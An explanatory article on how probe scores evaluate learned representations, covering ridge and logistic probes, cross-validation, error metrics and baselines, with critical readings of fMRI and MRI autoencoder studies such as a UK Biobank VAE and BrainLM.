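# Scoring learned representations by predicting age, sex, symptoms and other attributes: how probing works and how it misleads

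## What a probe is and how its score is computed

Probing measures what information a neural network's output carries. The network, called an encoder, turns an input (such as a brain scan, electrical recording, photograph or sentence) into a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's representation, or embedding. Researchers leave the encoder unchanged and train a much smaller model, the probe, to predict an attribute of the input from the list alone. The attribute is usually a covariate, meaning something recorded separately from the input, such as a person's age, sex, diagnosis or score on a symptom questionnaire. The representation's score is how well the probe predicts the covariate for people outside its training data.

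### Why reconstruction error is not enough

Many encoders are one half of an autoencoder. The encoder $f$ compresses an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into a shorter list of $k$ numbers, and a decoder $g$ rebuilds the input from that list. Training needs no labels. It adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction loss small, and the commonest form of that loss, as *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) gives it, is the squared difference between each of the $N$ training inputs and its rebuilt copy:

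$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-g(f(x_i))\rVert^2$$

A masked autoencoder is a variant that receives an input with parts hidden and learns to fill them in.

A low loss means that the decoder can reconstruct the input well, but the $k$ numbers may not be useful for anything else, because the loss weights every pixel equally. Suppose the signs of a disease account for a thousandth of the variance in a set of scans. An encoder that discards them raises its loss by only a thousandth of that variance, which would be hard to notice on a training curve. When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the $k$ directions along which the data vary most and drops the rest, regardless of what they contain.

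Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how useful those high-variance directions are for recognising objects in photographs. They filtered the images of TinyImageNet, a standard set of small pictures, and trained a classifier on what remained. The classifier reached 45% accuracy on test images with the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explain only 20%. They also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of photographs, identical except that one of each pair received an extra classification signal during training. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy could be as far apart as 50% and almost 90%. Reconstruction alone might never have found the better encoders, because they had help from labels, but the reconstruction error could not distinguish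 them from the worse ones. The mismatch also depends on the data, since for images without backgrounds the directions useful for reconstruction were useful for classification too.

In one mathematical example, the worse representation has the lower loss. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, built artificial data from noise plus two hidden directions. The strengths of the two directions depend on each other but have zero correlation, as happens when one strength follows the square of the other. PCA works from correlations, so it finds only one direction. A nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden unit recovers both. The linear autoencoder still has the lower reconstruction error on held-out data, because PCA is provably optimal for squared error, so choosing by loss would select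 the encoder that misses one of the directions.

Warner, Mago and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *ZUNA1.1*. They trained an autoencoder with 380 million parameters to fill in missing EEG signal (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) and tested it at several points during training. Between 50,000 and 575,000 steps, the reconstruction error on a dataset of brain signals that precede a movement fell from 1.09 to 1.02, but classification accuracy also fell, from 78% to 50%, which is chance level. On a depression dataset, accuracy hardly changed (91% and 90%). These figures are not strictly probe scores, because the team fine-tuned the encoder, training it further on each classification task. Longer training may not be the only cause of the fall in accuracy on the movement dataset, because the team also changed the loss and the pattern of hidden signal at 400,000 and 440,000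 steps, and most of the fall came after 400,000.

Conde Mendes and colleagues say that researchers now judge such representations almost exclusively by their performance on downstream tasks or by linear probing. An outside covariate, such as age, provides correct answers to score against, which the reconstruction loss does not.

### From a scan to a prediction

*Representation Learning for 3D Brain Imaging* (Falconnier, Trombetta and colleagues, 2026) is a recent benchmark that used probes to compare 18 brain-scan encoders. The scans came from two long-running studies, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), and the probes predicted sex, age and diagnosis.

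They froze the encoders' weights while training the probes. A trainable encoder would learn the covariate from the labels, and the score would then reflect both what the representation already held and what the encoder had just learned. The difference can be large. Warner and colleagues report that their EEG encoder did significantly worse frozen than fine-tuned.

The next step is to extract one vector per scan, or one per person if each person has a single scan. Encoders often output many vectors, one for each patch, slice or moment, so researchers must choose how to merge them. Ten of the 18 encoders accept only 2D images. For these, Falconnier and colleagues cut each brain into slices along all three axes, ran every slice through the encoder, averaged the vectors within each axis and joined the three averages end to end. ResNet-50, a popular image network, usually outputs 2,048 numbers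 per slice, which gives 6,144 numbers per scan.

The numbers in a representation can have very different scales, so researchers usually standardise them before fitting the probe, by subtracting each number's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation should be computed from the training people only. The researcher then fits the probe on the training people's vectors and covariates, and applies it, unchanged, to people it was not fitted on.

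### The probes

A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the representation's numbers. For a quantity such as age the standard choice is ridge regression. Let $X$ hold the standardised vectors, one row per training scan, and $y$ the ages. scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, a page from the manual of a widely used Python library, defines the ridge weights as the $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

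with a constant added to every prediction. The left-hand term is the ordinary squared error. The right-hand term is a penalty on large weights, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

The penalty is needed because a representation often has far more numbers than the dataset has scans. PPMI contributed only 266 scans of healthy people to the age task. With 6,144 adjustable weights, ordinary least squares could normally fit 266 ages perfectly, including their chance fluctuations. Correlated numbers in the representation make the problem worse, because many different sets of weights then fit about equally well. The scikit-learn manual gives an example with three data points and two identical columns. Without a penalty, any two weights that add up to 0.95 fit equally well, even 1,000 and −999.05. With $\alpha=0.5$, the only solution is 0.345 for each column, which lowers the total to 0.69. As $\alpha$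 grows, the weights approach zero and the probe ends up predicting the average age for everybody.

For a two-way attribute such as sex or diagnosis, the usual linear probe is logistic regression. It passes the weighted sum through a curve that runs from 0 to 1, giving the probability that person $i$, with vector $x_i$, belongs to the class labelled 1:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x_i+b)}}$$

Fitting chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

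$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The loss is small when the probe gives the correct class a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With more than two classes, the probe computes a separate weighted sum for each class, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities that add up to one.

Nonlinear probes can pick up information that no single weighted sum exposes. A nearest-neighbour probe finds the training people whose vectors are closest to the new person's and returns their average age or most common class. A small neural-network probe puts a layer of nonlinear units between the representation and the prediction. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used one with 20 such units.

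### Cross-validation

scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* page gives the reason for testing on separate data: a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score and predict nothing new. But a single split wastes data and leaves the result to the luck of the draw. In k-fold cross-validation the researcher divides the people into $k$ groups, often five, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until every group has served once as the test set. The score is the average over the five tests, and because the five training sets overlap, its uncertainty is harder to state than it looks. Stratified folds keep the share of each class about equal from group to group.

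The researcher must also choose the penalty strength, $\alpha$, without using the test fold. Trying eleven values and reporting the best test score would favor whichever value happened to suit the people in that fold. Nested cross-validation avoids this by running a second, inner cross-validation within each training portion to choose $\alpha$. The researcher then refits the probe on the whole training portion with the chosen $\alpha$ and scores it once on the outer test fold. Five outer folds, five inner folds and eleven candidate values require 275 inner fits and five final ones, which is practical for a linear probe on vectors already extracted.

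Falconnier and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. They set aside 20% of the data to tune the penalty by five-fold stratified cross-validation, trying strengths from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{4}$ as well as no penalty. They computed the final scores on the other 80% with 10,000 bootstrap rounds. Each round trains the probe on a random sample drawn with replacement and tests it on the people left out. They used the ".632" version, which adds 0.632 times the error on the people left out to 0.368 times the error on the training sample. This weighting offsets the smaller number of distinct people in each training sample.

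All of this assumes that the people in the test set are new to the model. ADNI supplied 4,929 scans from 1,674 people, nearly three each. If one person's scans are split between the training and test folds, a probe can do well by matching those scans, without learning anything general about age. Person-grouped cross-validation prevents this by putting all of a person's scans in the same fold. Falconnier and colleagues kept people separate at every stage and also checked that neither study overlapped with the encoders' training data. Either kind of overlap is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model before testing and inflates the score.

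### Errors in years

For a quantity such as age, with true value $y_i$ and prediction $\hat y_i$ for each of $N$ test people, the main measures are

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac1N\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean true age in the test set.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the probe's errors, in years. According to *A review of artificial intelligence-based brain age estimation and its applications*, it is the most widely used measure in that field. MAE is easy to interpret, but it does not distinguish consistent small errors from rare large ones. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 years give an MAE of 2, and so do errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8. Mean squared error (MSE) is 4 for the first set and 16 for the second, but a single spoiled scan can dominate it. Researchers often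 report its square root (RMSE), which is in years. None of these measures shows whether the probe guesses too old or too young.

An MAE is hard to interpret without knowing how much the ages vary. It should be compared with the MAE of a trivial predictor, which ignores the scan and always predicts the mean age. For ages that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, this baseline is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\,\sigma$. The healthy ADNI participants had a mean age of 74.7 years and a standard deviation of 7.4, so predicting 74.7 for everybody gives an MAE of about 5.9 years. Falconnier and colleagues report an MAE of 3.53 years for one image encoder, SwinViT, which is about 40% below the baseline, and 4.59 years for another, BrainAgeNext, which is 22% below it.

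The healthy PPMI participants varied more in age, with a standard deviation of 11.8 years and hence a trivial MAE of about 9.4 years. SwinViT's error on PPMI was 4.75 years, which is over a year worse than on ADNI but only about half the trivial MAE. Falconnier and colleagues interpret the lower ADNI errors as better performance and suggest that the larger number of healthy scans is the probable reason, but ADNI's narrower age range seems enough to explain them.

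$R^2$ compares a model's squared error with that of always predicting the test set's mean. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting that mean, and negative for anything worse. In practice, a trivial predictor has to use the training set's mean, so it usually scores slightly below 0. $R^2$ doesn't give the size of the error in years. *Accelerated brain ageing in migraine* reports an MAE of 6.44 years and an $R^2$ of 0.82 for a brain-age model evaluated by nested cross-validation on 1,318 healthy people. If the errors are roughly normal, those figures imply that the ages have a standard deviation of about 19 years. The same calculation gives SwinViT on ADNI an $R^2$ of only about 0.64, even though its MAE is little more than half as large.

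Correlation, written $r$, measures how closely predictions and true ages rise and fall together along a straight line. It doesn't change if the same constant is added to every prediction, or if every prediction is multiplied by the same positive factor. A probe that overestimated every age by exactly 10 years would have a correlation of 1, an MAE of 10 years and, on the ADNI ages, an $R^2$ of about −0.8. Both $r$ and $R^2$ also fall when the people tested are close in age, even if the model learned from a wide range of ages. *Mind the gap*, a paper on brain-age metrics, warns against reading such low values as a sign of a poor model. It also notes that a difference in mean age between the training and test sets lowers $R^2$ and raises MAE and RMSE.

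### Scores for classes

Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one class is rare. If 100 of 1,000 scans come from patients, a predictor that always answers "healthy" is 90% accurate but finds no patients. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, which here is 50% (100% for the healthy and 0% for the patients). Any predictor that ignores its input has an expected balanced accuracy of 50% with two classes and 20% with five. On a five-class test of mental imagery, Warner and colleagues report a score of 0.20 for both a dummy predictor and their longest-trained encoder.

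Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect how rare a condition is, so it can be high even when most of the people a probe flags are healthy. Suppose a probe recognises 80 of the 100 patients and 720 of the 900 healthy people. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, but it also flags 180 healthy people, so fewer than a third of those it flags are patients. If the condition were ten times rarer and the probe still recognised 80% of each group, its balanced accuracy would stay at 80%, but nearly all the people it flagged would be healthy.

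Both accuracies depend on a threshold, the probability above which the probe's answer counts as "patient". AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, with ties counting half. A trivial predictor gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not measure whether the probabilities are right, whether anyone has found a usable threshold, or how common the condition is.

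Unlike balanced accuracy, which only affects scoring, class rebalancing changes how the probe is trained so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Oversampling repeats the rare cases, or generates artificial ones resembling them, until the classes are equal in number. Undersampling discards cases from the common class. Class weights don't change the data but multiply the loss on each rare case, by nine in the example of 100 patients and 900 healthy people. Rebalancing should be done within the training folds, because copies of a patient made before the split can end up in both the training and test data.

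### What a score can support

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). They attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image network and compared these classifiers to thermometers, because they measure the network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, trained to recognise the objects in photographs, the probes' error fell at almost every step from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block tested. In a critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) credits Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues with perhaps the first such studies, in 2015, on numerical representations of words. Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the same classes as the network, but pointed out that any other set of labels could be used, as covariate probing does with attributes such as age and sex.

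People cite probe scores as evidence that a representation is useful for predicting a covariate, that it contains information about the covariate, or that the network uses that information. These three claims are easy to confuse.

The score comes closest to measuring usefulness. If a probe predicts age for new people with less error than the trivial predictor, the representation is of some use for predicting age in people like them. But the input may have been nearly as useful before encoding. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits and found that error fell from 8% to 2% through the first layers. A probe's score therefore needs a simple baseline, such as the score of the same probe on raw features, principal components or the output of an untrained network. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to defend, but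 that relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted from it are more defensible.

Knowing that a representation contains information about a covariate tells us little by itself, because processing can preserve or lose information about the input but never add any, so the raw scan always contains at least as much. Alain and Bengio's probes still improved with depth because the information became more accessible to a simple model. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of its raw data, where a person could act in time only on the photograph. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple or the labelled people too few. A high score is also ambiguous, because the probe may be relying on a confounder, a third variable tied to both the input and the covariate. For example, if most of the patients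 were scanned at one hospital, a probe trained to predict the disease can score well by detecting that hospital's scanner.

An ordinary probe score cannot establish that the network uses the information, because that is a claim about cause. The probe is a separate model, fitted afterwards, and fitting it does not test what the rest of the network does with the representation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. To test for use, researchers have to intervene by erasing the information from the representation, or replacing it with another input's, and then checking whether the network's output changes. Belinkov describes an experiment on language models in which erasing properties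 that probes could read very well did not necessarily make the models much worse at predicting words.

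## Two fMRI autoencoders scored on age, sex and symptom questionnaires

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of the brain called voxels, and repeats the measurement every second or two. In resting-state fMRI the person has no task to do. The recordings are large and noisy, so researchers usually compress them before analysis, for example with an autoencoder. Two groups have trained autoencoders on fMRI from UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, and judged the representations by how well they predicted age and other covariates. Both reported clearly better results than their baselines, but in each study at least one baseline did worse than a predictor that ignores the scan.

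### A variational autoencoder for whole-brain recordings

*Variational voxelwise rs-fMRI representation learning* (Geenjaar, White and Calhoun, 2021) used recordings from 12,314 participants aged 45 to 80 with no diagnosis or self-reported illness. Their mean age was 62.6 years, with a standard deviation of 7.41.

The network was a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of the $k$ numbers in the representation, and the decoder receives a random draw from those normal distributions. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus the penalty

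$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right)$$

which measures how far the distributions are from a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It pulls the representations of different inputs into one smooth cloud, so that a point between two real brains also decodes to something like a brain. The penalty is also a price on information. It reaches zero only when every input gets the same means and standard deviations, and such a representation would reveal nothing about the input.

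The standard VAE penalty can make a covariate such as age almost impossible to predict from the representation. In *Latent Representation Learning from 3D Brain MRI for Latent Analysis and Prediction in Multiple Sclerosis*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained several autoencoders on structural scans, which are still images of anatomy. Among people with multiple sclerosis, the representation from a plain autoencoder predicted age with an $R^2$ of 0.40. Adding the penalty to the same network lowered $R^2$ to 0.01.

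Each UK Biobank recording held 490 volumes of 53 × 63 × 52 voxels. Geenjaar and colleagues averaged every 15 consecutive volumes, about 11 seconds of scanning, which left 33 per person. They treated each averaged volume as a separate example and trained versions of the VAE that represented it with 64, 128, 256 or 512 numbers. They used the means as the representation, without the random draw.

They then predicted age with a nearest-neighbour probe and with support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance and penalises larger ones in proportion to the excess. They used the classification versions of both to predict sex. These probes received either the average of a person's 33 vectors or all 33 joined end to end, which makes 16,896 numbers for the largest VAE. They also trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network that processes the 33 vectors in order.

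Support vector regression on the joined vectors from the 512-number VAE predicted age best, with an MAE of 4.014 years, an $R^2$ of 0.5288 and a correlation of 0.727. Guessing the mean would give an MAE of about 5.9 years if the ages are roughly normal, so the probe removed about a third of that error. The squared correlation is also 0.529, so the predictions had almost no constant offset or scaling error. Geenjaar and colleagues cite an earlier supervised network, trained on age labels throughout, that reached an MAE of 3.54 years and an $R^2$ of 0.65 on the same dataset.

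All the UK Biobank figures come from a single split into training and test participants, because one pass through the data took about 45 minutes and training a VAE took up to 100 passes. With so many people, the choice of test participants probably matters little. If a fifth of them were in the test set, the standard error of the MAE would be only about 0.06 years. Random variation in training could matter more. The 128-number VAE did not converge well, which spoiled its scores, and with one run per size, we can't tell how much of the small gap between the 256-number and 512-number VAEs is chance.

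The best AUC for predicting sex was 0.994, from a support vector machine applied to each person's average vector from the 512-number VAE. A baseline built on principal components scored only slightly lower and beat the 128-number VAE. Geenjaar and colleagues call the task fairly trivial, and the score is little evidence for the encoder when a simple baseline nearly matches it.

The predictions of age and sex may rely largely on anatomy. An fMRI volume shows the brain's shape as well as its activity, and the predictions stayed about as good when each person's 33 vectors were averaged, which removes most of the change over time. *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) similarly reports that, of three masked autoencoders, the one that received whole volumes predicted age best, perhaps because whole volumes show the thinner cortex of older people. If the VAE also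 relies on anatomy, its representation is still useful for predicting age, but the age score is weak evidence that it captured anything about the brain's activity at rest.

### A baseline worse than guessing

The principal-component baseline had as many components as the VAE's representation had dimensions. Geenjaar and colleagues rescaled each component to unit variance, averaged the components over time and passed them to the same kinds of probe. Every VAE beat this baseline on age. The margin looks very large because the baseline's $R^2$ was about −5, too low to fit on the chart with the other results.

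An $R^2$ of −5 means a mean squared error six times the variance of the ages. If the test participants' ages vary as much as the whole sample's, the root mean squared error is

$$\sqrt{6}\times 7.41\approx 18\ \text{years}$$

Guessing the mean age for everyone gives an error of 7.4 years. Guessing 46 for everyone, or 79 for everyone, would also give an $R^2$ of about −5, and those ages are close to the youngest and oldest in the sample.

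A score this low suggests a fault in the baseline. A probe with a strong enough penalty can predict nearly the same age for everyone, which keeps $R^2$ near 0 even when its input is useless. The components probably weren't useless, since they predicted sex nearly as well as the VAE did. Something may have gone wrong in the regression, such as badly chosen settings or components whose scale differed between the training and test data, but Geenjaar and colleagues do not explain the score. They wanted to test whether a nonlinear encoder keeps more information about age than a linear one, but a comparison with a faulty baseline cannot show this.

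Guessing the mean age is a better baseline, and the VAE clearly beats it. Geenjaar and colleagues also cite an MAE of 4.66 years on the same dataset from independent component analysis, another linear compression method. The VAE's error is 0.65 years lower. This comparison is more informative than the one with the mean, but the two results come from different pipelines, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap.

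A table of correlations between brain regions would have been another simple baseline. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.507 for predicting age from such a table, without an encoder. This figure is not directly comparable with the VAE's 0.53 because the scans came from ABIDE, a collection of autism studies with a different range of ages. But it shows that a simple baseline for predicting age from resting-state fMRI can score far above zero.

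### Whether age is linear in the representation

Support vector regression always predicted age better than the nearest-neighbour probe. Geenjaar and colleagues took this as a sign that the representation is "linearly separable" for age rather than clustered by age. Since age is a quantity, linear separability would mean that a weighted sum of the representation's numbers predicts it well. Their abstract accordingly calls the probe a linear regressor.

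Support vector regression is not always linear, however. For a new vector $z$ it predicts

$$f(z)=b+\sum_i a_i\,K(z_i,z)$$

where the $z_i$ are training vectors, the $a_i$ are fitted weights, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar two vectors are. If $K$ is the dot product, $f$ reduces to a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$, and the probe is linear. A popular alternative is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel:

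$$K(z_i,z)=e^{-\gamma\lVert z_i-z\rVert^2}$$

With this kernel each training person's influence fades with distance, so the probe can follow curves and works more like a smoothed nearest-neighbour method.

Geenjaar and colleagues do not state which kernel they used. They ran most of their probes in RAPIDS, a software library from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The *SVR* page of the library's current manual lists the RBF kernel as the default for regression. They may well have selected a linear kernel instead, as their wording suggests.

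Even with a linear kernel, a win over nearest neighbours would be weak evidence. A nearest-neighbour probe usually gives all 512 numbers equal say in the distance between two people, so numbers unrelated to age can swamp the related ones. Huynh and colleagues' results include a counterexample. From 512-number representations they predicted scores on the Symbol Digit Modalities Test, which measures mental speed. Support vector regression had an MAE of 8.67 points and nearest neighbours 9.71, the same order that Geenjaar and colleagues found. Linear regression did worst of the seven methods tried, at 10.65. (Their support vector regression could use a linear kernel or any of three nonlinear ones, whichever did best in cross-validation.)

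This doesn't prove that the test scores depend nonlinearly on the representation, because linear regression with 512 weights may have overfitted. Linear regression predicted the same patients' ages better than nearest neighbours did, with an MAE of 6.3 years against 7.3. But guessing the mean gave an MAE of 7.2 years on the separate test set, so the nearest-neighbour probe had hardly learned anything.

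A more direct test fits a linear probe and a more flexible one to the same vectors, tunes both, and compares their scores. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* does this with structural brain scans. In one set of 15 comparisons, a small neural network always scored within 0.03 of the linear probe, so a weighted sum captured nearly everything that the network could extract.

Geenjaar and colleagues also suggest that the order of the volumes has no linear relation to age, because the LSTM did worse than support vector regression. But the LSTM's correlation was relatively good while its MAE and $R^2$ were poor, so it may have ranked people by age quite well but predicted the wrong ages. That could be a problem with fitting the LSTM, so the result doesn't settle whether the order of the volumes holds information about age.

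The LSTM was the best probe for schizophrenia in data from 325 people in the FBIRN study. Geenjaar and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation this time because predictions can vary widely between folds. They took the 256-number VAE trained on UK Biobank and continued training it on the FBIRN scans for up to 100 passes. They apparently didn't use the diagnoses in this training, since they describe the resulting representations as unsupervised. One pass gave the best average AUC, 0.745. More passes lowered the AUC, probably because the VAE overfitted the smaller dataset. Even with no further training, the UK Biobank VAE did better than one trained only on FBIRN.

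Principal components ranked last. An earlier supervised method had reached about 0.79 to 0.80 on FBIRN. The 0.745 is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from many combinations of probe and training length.

### BrainLM and its rescaled targets

In *BrainLM*, Ortega Caro, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a masked autoencoder on 61,038 UK Biobank recordings. They divided the brain into 424 regions, each with one signal over time, and took stretches of 200 time points. For the smallest model, they cut each region's signal into patches of 20 time points, giving 4,240 patches per stretch. They hid between 20% and 90% of the patches during training. Researchers still use BrainLM as a frozen comparison model, for example in *CoFlu-Brain* (2026).

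The covariates were age, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions), and symptoms of anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The neuroticism score runs from 0 to 12, based on 12 yes-or-no questions. The anxiety score, GAD-7, runs from 0 to 21. Ortega Caro and colleagues call the PTSD score PCL-5, the name of a standard checklist, but according to *Associations between testosterone and future PTSD symptoms*, UK Biobank asked only six questions adapted from that checklist.

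Their main results come from fine-tuning the encoder together with a small prediction network. They also froze the encoder and trained a support vector regression on its output. They call this "zeroshot" regression although, like other probes, it is trained on labelled examples.

Before fitting, they rescaled the targets. They standardised age (z-scoring) and mapped neuroticism onto 0 to 1 by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. For PTSD and anxiety, where most people score low and a few score high, they took logarithms of the scores before mapping them onto 0 to 1. The mean squared errors below are in these rescaled units. The frozen rows use the average of the encoder's output vectors, and M stands for million parameters.

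| Predictor | Age | PTSD | Anxiety | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the mean | about 1 | unknown | unknown | about 0.07 (estimate) |
| Support vector machine on raw signals | 2.0 | 0.034 | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Support vector regression on correlations | 0.659 | 0.022 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| LSTM on the region signals | 0.596 | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| BrainLM 13M, frozen | 0.697 | 0.026 | 0.122 | 0.098 |
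| BrainLM 111M, frozen | 0.863 | 0.025 | 0.097 | 0.077 |
| BrainLM 650M, frozen | 0.869 | 0.022 | 0.101 | 0.079 |
| BrainLM 13M, fine-tuned | 0.464 | 0.018 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| BrainLM 111M, fine-tuned | 0.503 | 0.015 | 0.073 | 0.069 |

Age is z-scored to a variance of 1, so guessing the mean gives a mean squared error of about 1, and $R^2$ is roughly 1 minus the error. The fine-tuned models have an $R^2$ of 0.54 and 0.50, and the frozen ones in the table range from 0.13 to 0.30. Other ways of training the model or merging its vectors gave errors as high as 0.92 with the model frozen (an $R^2$ of 0.08). If the ages have a standard deviation of about 7.5 years, as in other UK Biobank imaging samples, the root mean squared error is about 5.1 years for the best fine-tuned model and 6.3 years for the best frozen one.

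The raw-signal baseline failed the same way the principal components did. Its error of 2.0, twice that of guessing the mean, corresponds to about 10.6 years. The best fine-tuned model looks four times as accurate when compared with this baseline.

The correlation baseline is much stronger, and it predicted age at least as well as BrainLM did without fine-tuning. Its input is a table of correlations between the regions' signals, which requires no trained encoder. Its error on age was 0.659, about the same as the smallest frozen BrainLM's, given the spread that Ortega Caro and colleagues report for the two (0.036 and 0.069), and clearly lower than the larger models'.

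Fine-tuning put BrainLM well ahead of both the correlations and the LSTM. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from pretraining, because the comparison doesn't include the same network trained on the covariates from random starting weights. Ortega Caro and colleagues did include such a control when they forecast future brain activity, and it did much worse than the pretrained model. Geenjaar and colleagues' frozen VAE reached an $R^2$ of 0.53 on age, about the same as BrainLM after fine-tuning. The two groups used different selections of UK Biobank participants, but anatomy may again help explain why the VAE did as well, because BrainLM receives only one signal per region.

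### Why the symptom errors have no clear meaning

The errors of 0.015 for PTSD and 0.503 for age are on different scales, so the smaller number doesn't show that PTSD was predicted better. Converting each error into $R^2$ requires the variance of the rescaled target, which Ortega Caro and colleagues do not report. If the rescaled PTSD scores had a variance of 0.020, an error of 0.015 would mean an $R^2$ of 0.25, but with a variance of 0.015 the predictions would be no better than guessing the mean.

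Another UK Biobank study, *A Two-Sample Mendelian Randomization Study of Neuroticism and Sleep Bruxism*, gives a standard deviation of 3.21 for neuroticism scores in 380,506 participants. Dividing by the range of 12 and squaring gives a rough variance estimate of 0.072. The fine-tuned models' errors were 0.072 and 0.069, so their $R^2$ would be about 0 and 0.04. Every other method in the table would be worse than guessing the mean.

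The estimate is uncertain because it comes from the whole cohort, and people who volunteer for a scan may differ. *Association between neuroticism and brain-wide structural outcomes* (Gao, Taschler and colleagues, 2025) found that two-thirds of 36,901 scanned participants scored below 4. If scanned participants' scores vary less than the whole cohort's, BrainLM's results would look even worse. But if nobody in the subset reached 12, dividing by the smaller range would raise the variance and make the results look better.

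Even this rough calculation isn't possible for PTSD and anxiety, because of the logarithm. *Impact of post-traumatic stress disorder symptoms, childhood adversities and stressful life events* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives UK Biobank's mean anxiety score as 2.14, with a standard deviation of 3.37. But a logarithm stretches the low end of a scale and compresses the high end. If the formula was $\log(1+y)$, going from 0 to 1 on the anxiety questionnaire moves the rescaled score by 0.22, while going from 20 to 21 moves it by only 0.015. The variance of the rescaled score therefore depends on how many people have each score, which can't be worked out from the mean and standard deviation.

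Comparisons within one column are still valid. On PTSD, for example, the larger fine-tuned model's error was about a fifth lower than the LSTM's, whatever the variance. But if we don't know the variance, both models may have predicted PTSD poorly.

Rescaling can also affect the probe. Support vector regression ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance, which is 0.1 by default in NVIDIA's library. On z-scored age, that is about nine months, or a tenth of a standard deviation. On neuroticism rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is 1.2 points, or more than a third of a standard deviation. If Ortega Caro and colleagues kept a default like this, training their probe ignored much larger errors in neuroticism than in age, relative to each variable's standard deviation.

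### Does the score improve with model size?

In the frozen results, the error on age rises from 0.697 with 13 million parameters to 0.863 with 111 million and 0.869 with 650 million, so $R^2$ falls from about 0.30 to 0.13. The larger models' inputs contain some filler values, but leaving these out of the average made little difference. Ortega Caro and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the frozen results that performance scales with model size and that larger models learn more clinically significant information.

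The symptom and personality columns mostly fit the claim. PTSD error falls at each step, although the differences are small relative to their reported spread. Predictions of anxiety and neuroticism improve from 13 to 111 million parameters, then get slightly worse at 650 million. For neuroticism, if guessing the mean gives an error of about 0.07, the smallest model's 0.098 was worse than guessing, and the larger models only came closer to 0.07. That improvement could come from a probe that overfits less, without any extra information in the representation.

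The method of merging the vectors affected age error more than model size did. Ortega Caro and colleagues also tried using the single summary vector that the encoder produces for each recording. With that vector, the smallest model's age error was 0.922 instead of 0.697, though this varied a lot between runs. The two larger models had lower age errors, 0.858 and 0.876, while PTSD error rose from 0.021 to 0.026 for the largest model.

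The two larger models also differ in their patches, which cover several neighbouring regions, and in the scale of their recordings. Either difference could have affected the probe scores, so size may not explain the worse results on age or the better ones on anxiety. Between these two models, reconstruction of the hidden patches improved slightly with size, from an $R^2$ of 0.241 to 0.257, and age error barely changed.

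More pretraining data reduced error more consistently, but only slightly. Ortega Caro and colleagues compared 13-million-parameter models trained on 1% and on 100% of the UK Biobank training data, at three levels of masking. The frozen error was lower with the full data in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 20% of the patches hidden, using the full data reduced the age error only from 0.836 to 0.826.

### A latent diffusion autoencoder

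In *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders*, Lozupone, Bria and colleagues (2025) scored a newer kind of autoencoder in much the same way, using structural scans from ADNI. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in small steps, and once trained it can produce a new image from pure noise. In this autoencoder, the encoder summarises a scan in 768 numbers, which the diffusion model uses to remove noise from a noisy, compressed copy of the same scan. Training rewards the encoder for supplying information that the diffusion model lacks.

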